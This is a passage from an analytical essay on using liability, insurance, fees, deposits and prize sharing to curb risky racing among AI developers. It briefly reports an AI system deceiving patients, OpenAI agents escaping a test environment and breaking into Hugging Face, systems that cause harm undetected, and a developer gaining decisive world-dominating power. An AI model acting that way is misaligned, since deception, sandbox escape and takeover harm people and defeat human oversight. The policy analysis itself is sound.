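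The mismatch should be smaller in a suit for damages. Supporters of a windfall clause must pay to draft it before anyone knows whether there will be a windfall, whereas victims' lawyers can work for a share of the award. In the tobacco litigation, which Leike also discusses, the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. Spending more on lawyers also brings diminishing returns. An ordinary winner would therefore probably pay some damages, though late and less than the full amount, and liability would lower the value of winning.

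### A winner the government depends on

A government may protect a company it needs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without warrants. Customers filed 33 lawsuits against AT&T, Verizon and other companies, according to the Associated Press (2011). *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008) describes several forms of retroactive immunity that lawmakers considered. Congress adopted one of them in July 2008.

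The new law required courts to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on a court order, a national security letter or an official directive (Willamette Law Online, 2011). The Attorney General issued the certificates as soon as the law passed (ZwillGen, *Telecoms Celebrate New Year with End to TSP Lawsuits*). A federal appeals court upheld the immunity in December 2011. On the same day, it allowed a suit against the government to continue (Rozenshtein, 2011, *Ninth Circuit Upholds Telecom Immunity for Warrantless Wiretapping*), but that suit eventually failed too.

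Secrecy made the immunity harder to oppose. In the Congressional Record's *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), Senator Russ Feingold calls the bill "a capitulation" and complains that more than 70 senators knew almost nothing about the surveillance programme. Senators voting on immunity for an AI developer might know just as little about what its models did for the military.

The telephone companies received immunity for work the government had asked them to do. A developer whose commercial product caused a blackout would have a weaker case, but a government that relied on its models for defence might still not want it to go bankrupt. Governments can also protect a company because they depend on it for money. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict over "light" cigarettes. More than 30 states supported a smaller bond because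 they feared that the company would miss its next payment to them under the 1998 tobacco settlement, and the judge reduced the bond.

Governments can also limit liability in advance. In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act capped total liability for an American nuclear accident at $560 million, because companies would not build reactors without such a limit. The cap is now about $16 billion. Each plant carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused it.

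A plant's owner therefore pays no more of this second charge for its own accident than for another owner's. Like the shared loss in Tan's race, the charge gives an owner little reason to be more careful than its rivals. But owners have other reasons to be careful, because an accident would still cost them the reactor and federal regulators inspect every plant. A similar cap for AI would weaken deterrence more if developers faced lighter regulation and could keep selling the model that caused the harm.

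A liability cap reduces the expected cost of an accident from the day it becomes law, whereas retroactive immunity affects earlier decisions only if developers expect it. Few developers can be sure of immunity, because the federal government may turn against a leading developer, as President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology shows. Developers who hope for immunity have a reason to make themselves useful to the government, but doing so may not make their models safer.

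### A winner that moves abroad

Moving abroad protects a company only if its assets move too. In 2001, the Australian building-materials company James Hardie left its asbestos liabilities with an underfunded foundation and moved its headquarters to the Netherlands. Its factories and customers stayed where they were. After a public inquiry, union boycotts and threats of legislation, the company agreed to pay up to 35% of its annual cash flow to victims. A suit against the foundation could not have secured this money, but political pressure did because the company still had a business to lose in Australia.

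A developer could move its weights more easily than James Hardie could move a factory, but it would still need large data centres to earn money from them. American courts can undo transfers that a company makes to keep assets from its creditors. The developer could instead sell its model to a foreign company at a fair price. In its longer report on the windfall clause, the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, concluded that such a sale would bring the seller no advantage, because the clause would apply to the proceeds. Nor would a sale help the developer avoid damages if claimants can seize the proceeds before the money leaves the country.

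A developer might also spread its assets across several countries before any accident, for reasons other than avoiding a judgment. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) recommends this for a company building AGI, because foreign data centres and legal barriers would reassure foreign investors by making it harder for the US government to expropriate the company. They could also obstruct an American court trying to collect damages. But Bostrom points out that other governments could seize data centres on their own territory, so claimants might have more places to collect if foreign courts recognised the American judgment. Weil's proposed treaties on enforcing judgments would matter most here. Foreign rivals that never submit to an American court are a separate problem.

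### A winner that can defy the state

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first developer of superintelligence might be able to build an army quickly, disarm other military powers and stop anyone else from developing a rival system. A court could not force a developer with that much power to pay a judgment.

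A company could escape payment with much less power than that. The Future of Humanity Institute warns that a company with windfall profits might bribe or threaten judges, lawmakers and witnesses. It suggests choosing courts with wide jurisdiction and giving the beneficiaries a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help it in litigation. These measures would help against a company with better lawyers, but they only work if the company still obeys a court or government. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause alone probably cannot stop a company that deliberately breaks its commitments.

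Bova and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, companies that pledge early rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead, because a race without the pledge would be more dangerous for them. But that danger ends with the race. In the earlier example, the winner gives away half its winnings and regards those gifts as 40% as bad as a disaster. After a safe victory, its payoff is 0.8 if it keeps the promise and 1 if it breaks it. If every company expects the winner to break its promise, the pledge doesn't make the race safer.

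### Liability that only losers pay

Damages are also due after the race, so the same problem weakens deterrence. In the two-lab contest, suppose claimants can collect from the winner with probability q. The winner's expected payment after a disaster is then q × L, and each lab chooses a risk of

**p = V ÷ (3(V + qL))**

If the winner keeps the prize after a disaster, the risk is V ÷ (3qL), capped at 100%. The table shows the results when liability equals the prize.

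| Chance that claimants can collect from the winner | Risk if a disaster destroys the prize | Risk if the winner keeps the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 33% |
| 50% | 22% | 67% |
| 10% | 30% | 100% |
| None | 33% | 100% |

When claimants can collect nothing, both labs take the same risk as they would without liability. A larger award would not reduce the risk, because the winner would not pay it either.

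Liability can make the race more intense if only losers have to pay. Suppose a company would be worth $1.5 trillion after finishing first and $1 trillion after finishing second, and it expects to owe $50 billion for accidents during the race. If it must pay either way, the prize for finishing first rather than second is $500 billion. If it escapes payment by winning, the prize rises to $550 billion. The company still has some reason to prevent accidents, since it may lose.

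### Doubts about decisive advantage

This argument is strongest when the winner can defy the state, but there are reasons to doubt that a company could become that powerful. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online discussion of Bostrom's definition, one participant considered a team with a $1 billion budget that became 10,000 times as productive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this team would produce only a modest fraction of world output. He thought other people were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to take theirs.

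The first part of that reply has weakened since 2014. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so it would have to grow about 150-fold to reach the same $10 trillion. The second part still has force. Forethought considers a private company less likely to dominate the world than a government project, because the company's government starts with far more military power and can monitor the company or take it over. If the government took the company over, victims might be unable to sue because the government is immune. But the company's owners could also lose the prize, so the prospect of a takeover might discourage racing.

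In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses historical analogies to argue that a decisive advantage could also develop slowly, without a sudden jump in capability. A lead of a few months becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If AI research becomes ten times as fast, three months of work brings as much progress as two and a half years did before.

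Slow development would give governments more time to act, but courts might still not have enough. The telephone customers' suits lasted more than five years, and the Supreme Court settled the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* spill 19 years after the accident. In Gan's example of a three-lab race, the takeoff lasts 18 months, so claimants who sued over an accident at the start could still be waiting for a judgment when the race ended.

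### Executives and investors

Executives may still be held legally responsible even if their company is too important to bankrupt. Shareholders normally risk only what they invested, but executives can be liable for wrongs they personally commit, and prosecutors can charge them with crimes.

Personal liability could deter an executive more than corporate liability deters the company, because an executive receives only a small part of the prize. Suppose an executive owns 1% of a company racing for $500 billion. Skipping a test raises the company's chance of winning by 1 percentage point, which is worth $50 million to the executive, but it also raises the chance of disaster by 1 point. If courts would take the executive's $15 billion fortune after half of such disasters, skipping the test adds $75 million to the executive's expected loss.

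In practice, claimants would have to prove that the executive was personally at fault, and companies often promise to cover executives' legal costs. In the James Hardie case, a court banned the former chief executive from managing companies for 15 years but fined him only A$350,000, for misleading the market rather than for the asbestos. Governments can also extend immunity to individuals. JURIST's *US appeals court upholds telecom company immunity law* (2011) reports that the 2008 surveillance law barred suits against "any person" who had assisted the intelligence agencies. A winner that could defy the state could also protect its executives.

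### Developers that do not know how the race will end

A developer deciding whether to run a test cannot know whether winning would put it beyond the reach of the law. It has to take liability into account as long as it might still have to pay a judgment. But even a small chance of escaping payment can dominate its decision, because the victories that would let it escape may also be the most valuable.

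Suppose an ordinary victory is worth $500 billion, and a month of tests lowers both the developer's chance of winning and the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point. After a disaster, claims succeed half the time, and the award would be $1.5 trillion, which the developer could pay. Skipping the tests raises the developer's expected winnings by $5 billion and its expected liability by $7.5 billion, so it runs them.

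Now suppose there is a 10% chance that winning would bring a decisive advantage, worth $20 trillion to the developer, and that it would then pay no damages. The average prize rises to $2.45 trillion. Skipping the tests now raises the developer's expected winnings by $24.5 billion and its expected liability by only $6.75 billion. With these figures, the developer would skip the tests if the chance of a decisive advantage were above about 1.2%. At a 10% chance, it would still run them if a decisive victory were worth no more than an ordinary one.

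In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that uncertainty makes liability more effective. In his account, the leader faces Knightian uncertainty: it cannot assign reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes, so it cannot tell whether an unsafe system would cause a survivable disaster or an existential one, and cannot safely ignore either. The argument could be extended to enforcement, since the leader also cannot tell whether courts will be able to make it pay.

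But uncertainty alone does not make a developer cautious. In the example with only the $500 billion prize, suppose the chance that claimants can collect is between 10% and 90%. Skipping the tests then adds between $750 million and $6.75 billion to expected liability, compared with a gain of $5 billion. The developer runs the tests if it plans for the highest liability and skips them if it expects the lowest. Planning for the worst could also encourage racing, if the developer thinks the worst outcome is a rival gaining decisive advantage. Tan's proposal depends less than ordinary liability does on the developer's guess about whether claimants can collect, because the leader would hand over the money before deployment.

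## Proposals to charge for risk before the race is decided

A developer that might escape every judgment after winning still has to obey the law while it is racing. Most of the proposals in this section charge it for risk during that time, and one makes winning less valuable. As before, a developer cuts a safety step when

**Δw × V > Δh × s × min(D, K)**

| Proposal | Change to the condition |
|---|---|
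| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer also pays after small, more frequent accidents |
| Compulsory insurance | K rises for developers with few assets |
| Fees and deposits | The developer pays in advance, so K matters less |
| Shared residual liability | The developer also pays if an insolvent rival causes a disaster |
| Prize sharing | V falls |

Suppose again that a developer is racing for a $1 trillion prize, and that a month of tests would cost it $20 billion in expected winnings and lower the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point. The disaster would do $4 trillion of harm, claims succeed half the time, and the developer can pay at most $200 billion. Skipping the tests adds $40 billion to expected harm but only $1 billion to the developer's expected liability.

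### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or stops the courts from working. Weil would therefore have them charge for that risk through punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that they can handle. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he gives the example of a system that did limited harm but could have done far more. The odds were one in 10,000 that it would kill a million people, and one in a million that it would wipe out humanity. Counting only people alive today, the expected toll is 100 deaths from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, punitive damages would be $81 billion. If the jury put the chance of extinction at one in ten million, the damages would be $9 billion.

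Weil would charge most for accidents when preventing them would also make a catastrophe less likely. The deceptive AI system in his drug-trial example has a fault that could do far more damage elsewhere. The break-in at Hugging Face may be a real example, since OpenAI's agents did limited harm by escaping from a test environment.

In the example, suppose the fault that the tests would find is 20 times as likely to cause a near miss as a disaster. Skipping the tests then raises the chance of a near miss by 20 points. To charge the developer for the full $40 billion of expected harm, courts would have to award about $400 billion per near miss, twice what the developer can pay. But even if it pays only $200 billion, its expected liability for near misses rises by 20% × 50% × $200 billion, or $20 billion. With the $1 billion for the disaster itself, this is just enough to make the developer run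 the tests.

If near misses were only twice as likely as disasters, they would add $2 billion, and the developer would skip the tests. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do great damage without getting caught. Weil expects some systems to fail in the attempt, or to reveal themselves because they care only about a narrow task. He also says the rule needs few actual cases, because developers respond to the awards they expect. But he concedes that other policies would have to deal with kinds of catastrophe that give no warning.

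Developers might also reduce near misses without reducing the larger danger. If a developer trained its model not to deceive patients but did nothing about its general tendency to deceive, near misses might fall from 20 per disaster to two. Expected liability would then fall from $21 billion to $3 billion, though the risk of disaster would be unchanged. Weil shares this worry, and his formula reduces the problem by charging less for harms that a developer can fix separately from the larger danger. A jury would have to recognise those harms, however.

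A developer could also conceal near misses, and larger awards would give it more reason to do so. Mandatory reporting helps only if the law is clear about what to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems but not for the general-purpose models inside them.

Juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities from the testimony of opposing experts. Weil thinks their errors do little damage if awards are right on average, but that is true only if the developer can pay the high awards. If half of juries award nothing and half award $400 billion, the average award is $200 billion, but a developer with $200 billion pays only $100 billion on average. The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed a fixed formula in which damages rise with the number of warning signs an accident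 shows. This would limit juries' discretion, but Weil finds it arbitrary.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such awards would send developers a noisy signal, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than precautions. Awards this far above the actual harm would also conflict with the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages. Weil does not expect courts to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness on their own, but a state legislature could. He thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might also ease the constitutional problem.

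### Compulsory insurance

Near-miss damages would add only $100 million to the expected liability of a rival with $1 billion, which would give that rival an advantage over a richer developer. Weil's plan also includes compulsory insurance, which would reduce that advantage. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of cover. The developer could release the system only if an insurer offered that cover at a price the developer could afford.

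Suppose the regulator requires $100 billion of insurance cover, and skipping the tests raises a developer's premium by the full expected cost to the insurer.

| Developer's own assets | Added cost of skipping the tests without insurance | Added cost with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $505 million |

(The figures leave out near-miss damages.)

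The richer developer's added cost is now three times its rival's instead of 200 times. Insurance therefore reduces the advantage of having few assets, but neither developer would give up $20 billion of expected winnings to avoid these costs. The cover may also be unavailable, because Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually have a limit of around $10 billion. He would let developers prove that they could buy more, and use punitive damages for risks above the limit.

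The table also assumes that the insurer knows whether the developer ran the tests. If it doesn't, insurance can make the developer less careful, an effect known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares moral hazard with the ways insurers can make their customers safer. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for dangerous conduct, leave part of each loss uninsured, or refuse coverage. Insurance improves care when these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

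Insurance can reduce risk most when companies would otherwise take too little care because they could not pay for the harm they might cause, are racing or are overconfident. Trout finds all three problems in frontier AI. But some insurers have underpriced their coverage to win customers, or encouraged companies to complete checklists or hide information instead of reducing risk.

Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks at a few major developers, and rejects a broader requirement that covers routine losses. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. A monopoly insurer would have no competitor to undercut, and the developers that owned it would lose money if it set prices too low. The law would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that serve only the company that owns them. Trout does not expect this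 arrangement to develop without legislation.

One objection is that nobody knows how to price a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil replies that writing detailed safety rules requires even more knowledge, because regulators would need to know how to prevent the catastrophe as well as how likely it is. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes that investors set the price instead of insurers. They would buy bonds that carry part of a developer's liability and would demand a higher return for a more dangerous system, which would raise the developer's cost of capital. The proposal concerns unpredictable behaviour by today's AI systems, not existential threats.

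### Fees and deposits paid in advance

Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure catastrophes that private insurers cannot cover. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run. If the fee equals expected harm, and the tests lower the chance of a $4 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%, running them cuts the fee from $80 billion to $40 billion. That saving is twice the $20 billion cost of waiting.

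A fee can work where damages fail because it is based on the expected harm instead of the full harm. A developer can pay a $40 billion fee more easily than $4 trillion in damages, and the government can collect the fee in advance, even for a risk of extinction. However careful it was, a developer that could not raise the $40 billion could not train the model.

The fee must also fall when a developer takes more care. Trout recommends basing it on the computing power used in training, which on its own would reward smaller training runs but not better testing. He criticises the fees in the American nuclear indemnity scheme for a similar fault, because they depended on a plant's maximum power output and did not reward safer operation.

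The government would estimate the risks by surveying independent experts and the developers. Respondents would also predict each other's answers, and would earn more for answers that were more common than predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using its own estimate. Rivals might exaggerate a developer's risk to raise its fee, which is one reason he wants most respondents to be independent. The fees could pay for safety research, with the government contributing more to projects that attract money from several developers.

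A deposit requires less agreement about probabilities. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes that a developer forfeit its deposit if it deploys without a safety certificate. An independent custodian or a separate legal entity would hold the money, out of the developer's reach. If certification requires the month of tests, a deposit of just over $20 billion is enough to make the developer wait. Damages would have to be $4 trillion to have the same effect.

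The required deposit rises with the value of winning. If winning were worth $20 trillion, the deposit would have to exceed $400 billion. When Texas required oil producers to post bonds, many of those with poor records left the industry, but a wealthy AI developer might forfeit the money.

### Making rivals pay

If a developer cannot pay the full damages from a disaster, its rivals could pay the rest. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and models it on the associations through which insurers cover the claims of insolvent competitors. Each rival's share would depend on how risky that rival was.

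Suppose developer B has $50 billion and causes a $300 billion disaster. Under shared liability, its rivals owe the other $250 billion, and developer A's share is $150 billion. If B's system has a 5% chance of causing the disaster and claims succeed half the time, A expects to pay $3.75 billion when B wins. Lowering B's risk to 4% would save A $750 million, compared with nothing if liability were not shared, so A would have good reason to pay for an audit of B or share a safety tool with it.

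Friedman expects rivals to agree on safety practices, commission outside audits and share tools for controlling AI systems. Such tools are hard to profit from because others can copy them, but under shared liability each developer would benefit when its rivals used them. Developers could also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

Sharing losses might make B less careful, because others would pay for part of the harm. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after B has exhausted its own money. B then loses $50 billion with or without sharing, so its incentive to be careful stays the same. He notes that ordinary liability has the same moral hazard, except that the public bears the unpaid losses. If rivals bear them instead, they have more reason to watch a developer that becomes reckless.

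Bankrupting a developer could itself be harmful if the developer was close to a safety breakthrough or if a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. Friedman therefore considers letting rivals contribute earlier, perhaps as a loan to the developer.

The race complicates this peer pressure because A might save $750 million by making B safer but could gain $20 billion by delaying B for a month. A therefore has a reason to demand slow tests even when they do little good, and B has a reason to refuse. An outside auditor could judge which demands were reasonable. Friedman also suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, though the exemption would need limits so that developers could not use the agreements to keep out competitors.

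Shared liability also makes losing to a reckless rival more expensive. In the example, this increases A's incentive to win by as much as $3.75 billion, which is small compared with a $1 trillion prize.

Friedman suggests dividing the bill by riskiness, approximated from computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures measure a developer's size more directly than its caution, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. A rival with few assets might also be unable to pay its share.

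### Sharing the prize

Raising L stops working once a developer cannot pay more, but lowering V has no such limit. Suppose the winner of the $1 trillion race has to give the runner-up 40% of the prize. The winner keeps $600 billion and the runner-up gets $400 billion, so the difference between first and second place falls to $200 billion. Waiting a month then costs $4 billion instead of $20 billion, and the award needed to make the developer run the tests falls from $4 trillion to $800 billion. If the runner-up gets 49%, an award of $80 billion is enough, and the developer can pay that.

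Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how large the share should be. With a share of S for the follower, a player prefers to lead when (1 − 2S) × (1 − p) × V is greater than the investment cost, I. To postpone deployment until it benefits the two players together, the share must be

**S = pR ÷ (I + 2pR)**

In the earlier example, the chance of ruin (p) is 20%, the investment costs 100 and ruin costs each player 1,000 (R). The share is then 200 ÷ 500, or 40%.

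| Cost of ruin to each player | Liability needed | Share of the prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 48.8% |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 49.9% |

The necessary liability grows without limit, while the necessary share never exceeds half. Tan's liability rule also leaves a gap between the racing threshold and the break-even point. Sharing closes this gap because the two are equal at the critical share.

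The two-lab contest gives a similar result. Suppose the runner-up receives a share of the prize whenever the winner still has it.

| Runner-up's share | Risk if a disaster destroys the prize and nobody is liable | Risk if the winner keeps the prize and owes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 40% | 14% | 67% |
| 49% | 2% | 7% |

In the first case, sharing works without any liability because the runner-up also loses its share in a disaster. A tax that simply took part of the prize would leave the risk at 33%, since it would reduce a lab's possible gain and loss in the same proportion. In the second case, the labs lose nothing in a disaster unless they face some liability, but a smaller gap between first and second place makes a modest liability much more effective.

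Removing the contest has a large effect in Gan's model too. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083. Without the contest, this threshold drops to 0.0075, even though the lab still ignores other labs' losses.

A windfall clause usually directs the winner's money to good causes instead of its rival. Each dollar then narrows the gap between winner and loser less than a payment to the rival would, but the loser may value the gifts too. Bova and colleagues ask whether a leader would agree to such a clause. In the earlier race with full enmity, a leader that was 0.3 ahead chose a safety level of 0.3, which gave it an expected payoff of 0.3. If it regards gifts to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, pledging about 80% of the winnings would let it choose complete safety. Its expected payoff would rise to 0.68 because it would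 no longer face a 70% risk of losing everything.

Bova and colleagues would make the pledge binding only once every competitor had joined, so no company would have to make the sacrifice alone. This gives every competitor, including any foreign one, a veto. The pledge also depends on the winner honouring it, so it has the same enforcement problem as damages. Sharing a company's profits does not share any military or political power that comes with its lead.

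Sharing too much of the prize can also delay development. If the follower gets half the prize without paying to develop the system, each player would rather let the other develop it. Tan accepts some excess delay because the losses it causes are finite and recoverable, while those from global ruin may not be. This argument is weaker for disasters that society could survive, because the benefits lost through delay might exceed the harm prevented.

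Tan also recommends prize sharing to make monitoring safer. Monitoring lets a leader slow down if it can verify that its rival is far behind. But near the end of the race, monitoring can also show a rival that it is about to lose, and that rival might rush out an unsafe system. The rival has less reason to do this if second place still earns a good share of the prize.

### Direct limits on extreme risks

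Some models favour regulation over a larger charge when the possible harm is extreme. Chen and Hua distinguish research that reduces an AI product's risks in general from research that targets only its extreme risk. *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, an earlier version of their paper, gives self-driving vehicles as an example of such a product. In their model, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of general safety research but not of targeted research, so regulation that limits the extreme risk can do better.

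The distinction also matters for near misses. Suppose a car manufacturer can do two kinds of research. One prevents both ordinary crashes and a fault that could disable every car at once, while the other prevents only the fault. Higher damages for crashes encourage the first kind but not the second. Weil's punitive damages have the same weakness if the worst AI failures have little in common with the accidents that reach court.

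Regulators can also control when people get access to an AI model. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. Under staged access, the bank can use a powerful model before the attacker can. Liability for a breach determines how hard the bank works to find and repair flaws during that time.

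Full liability is not always best in this model. When the attacker expects the bank to repair its software, the attacker searches faster to find flaws before they disappear. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start supports higher liability because the bank can do more while the attacker has no access. If the head start is long enough, full liability is best. But delay also keeps the AI model from other users, and Gans finds that a shorter head start with partial liability can be better if early access is valuable to them.

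The model does not include a race between developers, but a common release delay could affect one. If every developer had to give defenders the same head start, none would lose its place in the product market by complying, so Δw would be close to zero. The delay would have less effect on a race to automate AI research, because a developer could use its newest AI system internally to help build the next one during the delay.
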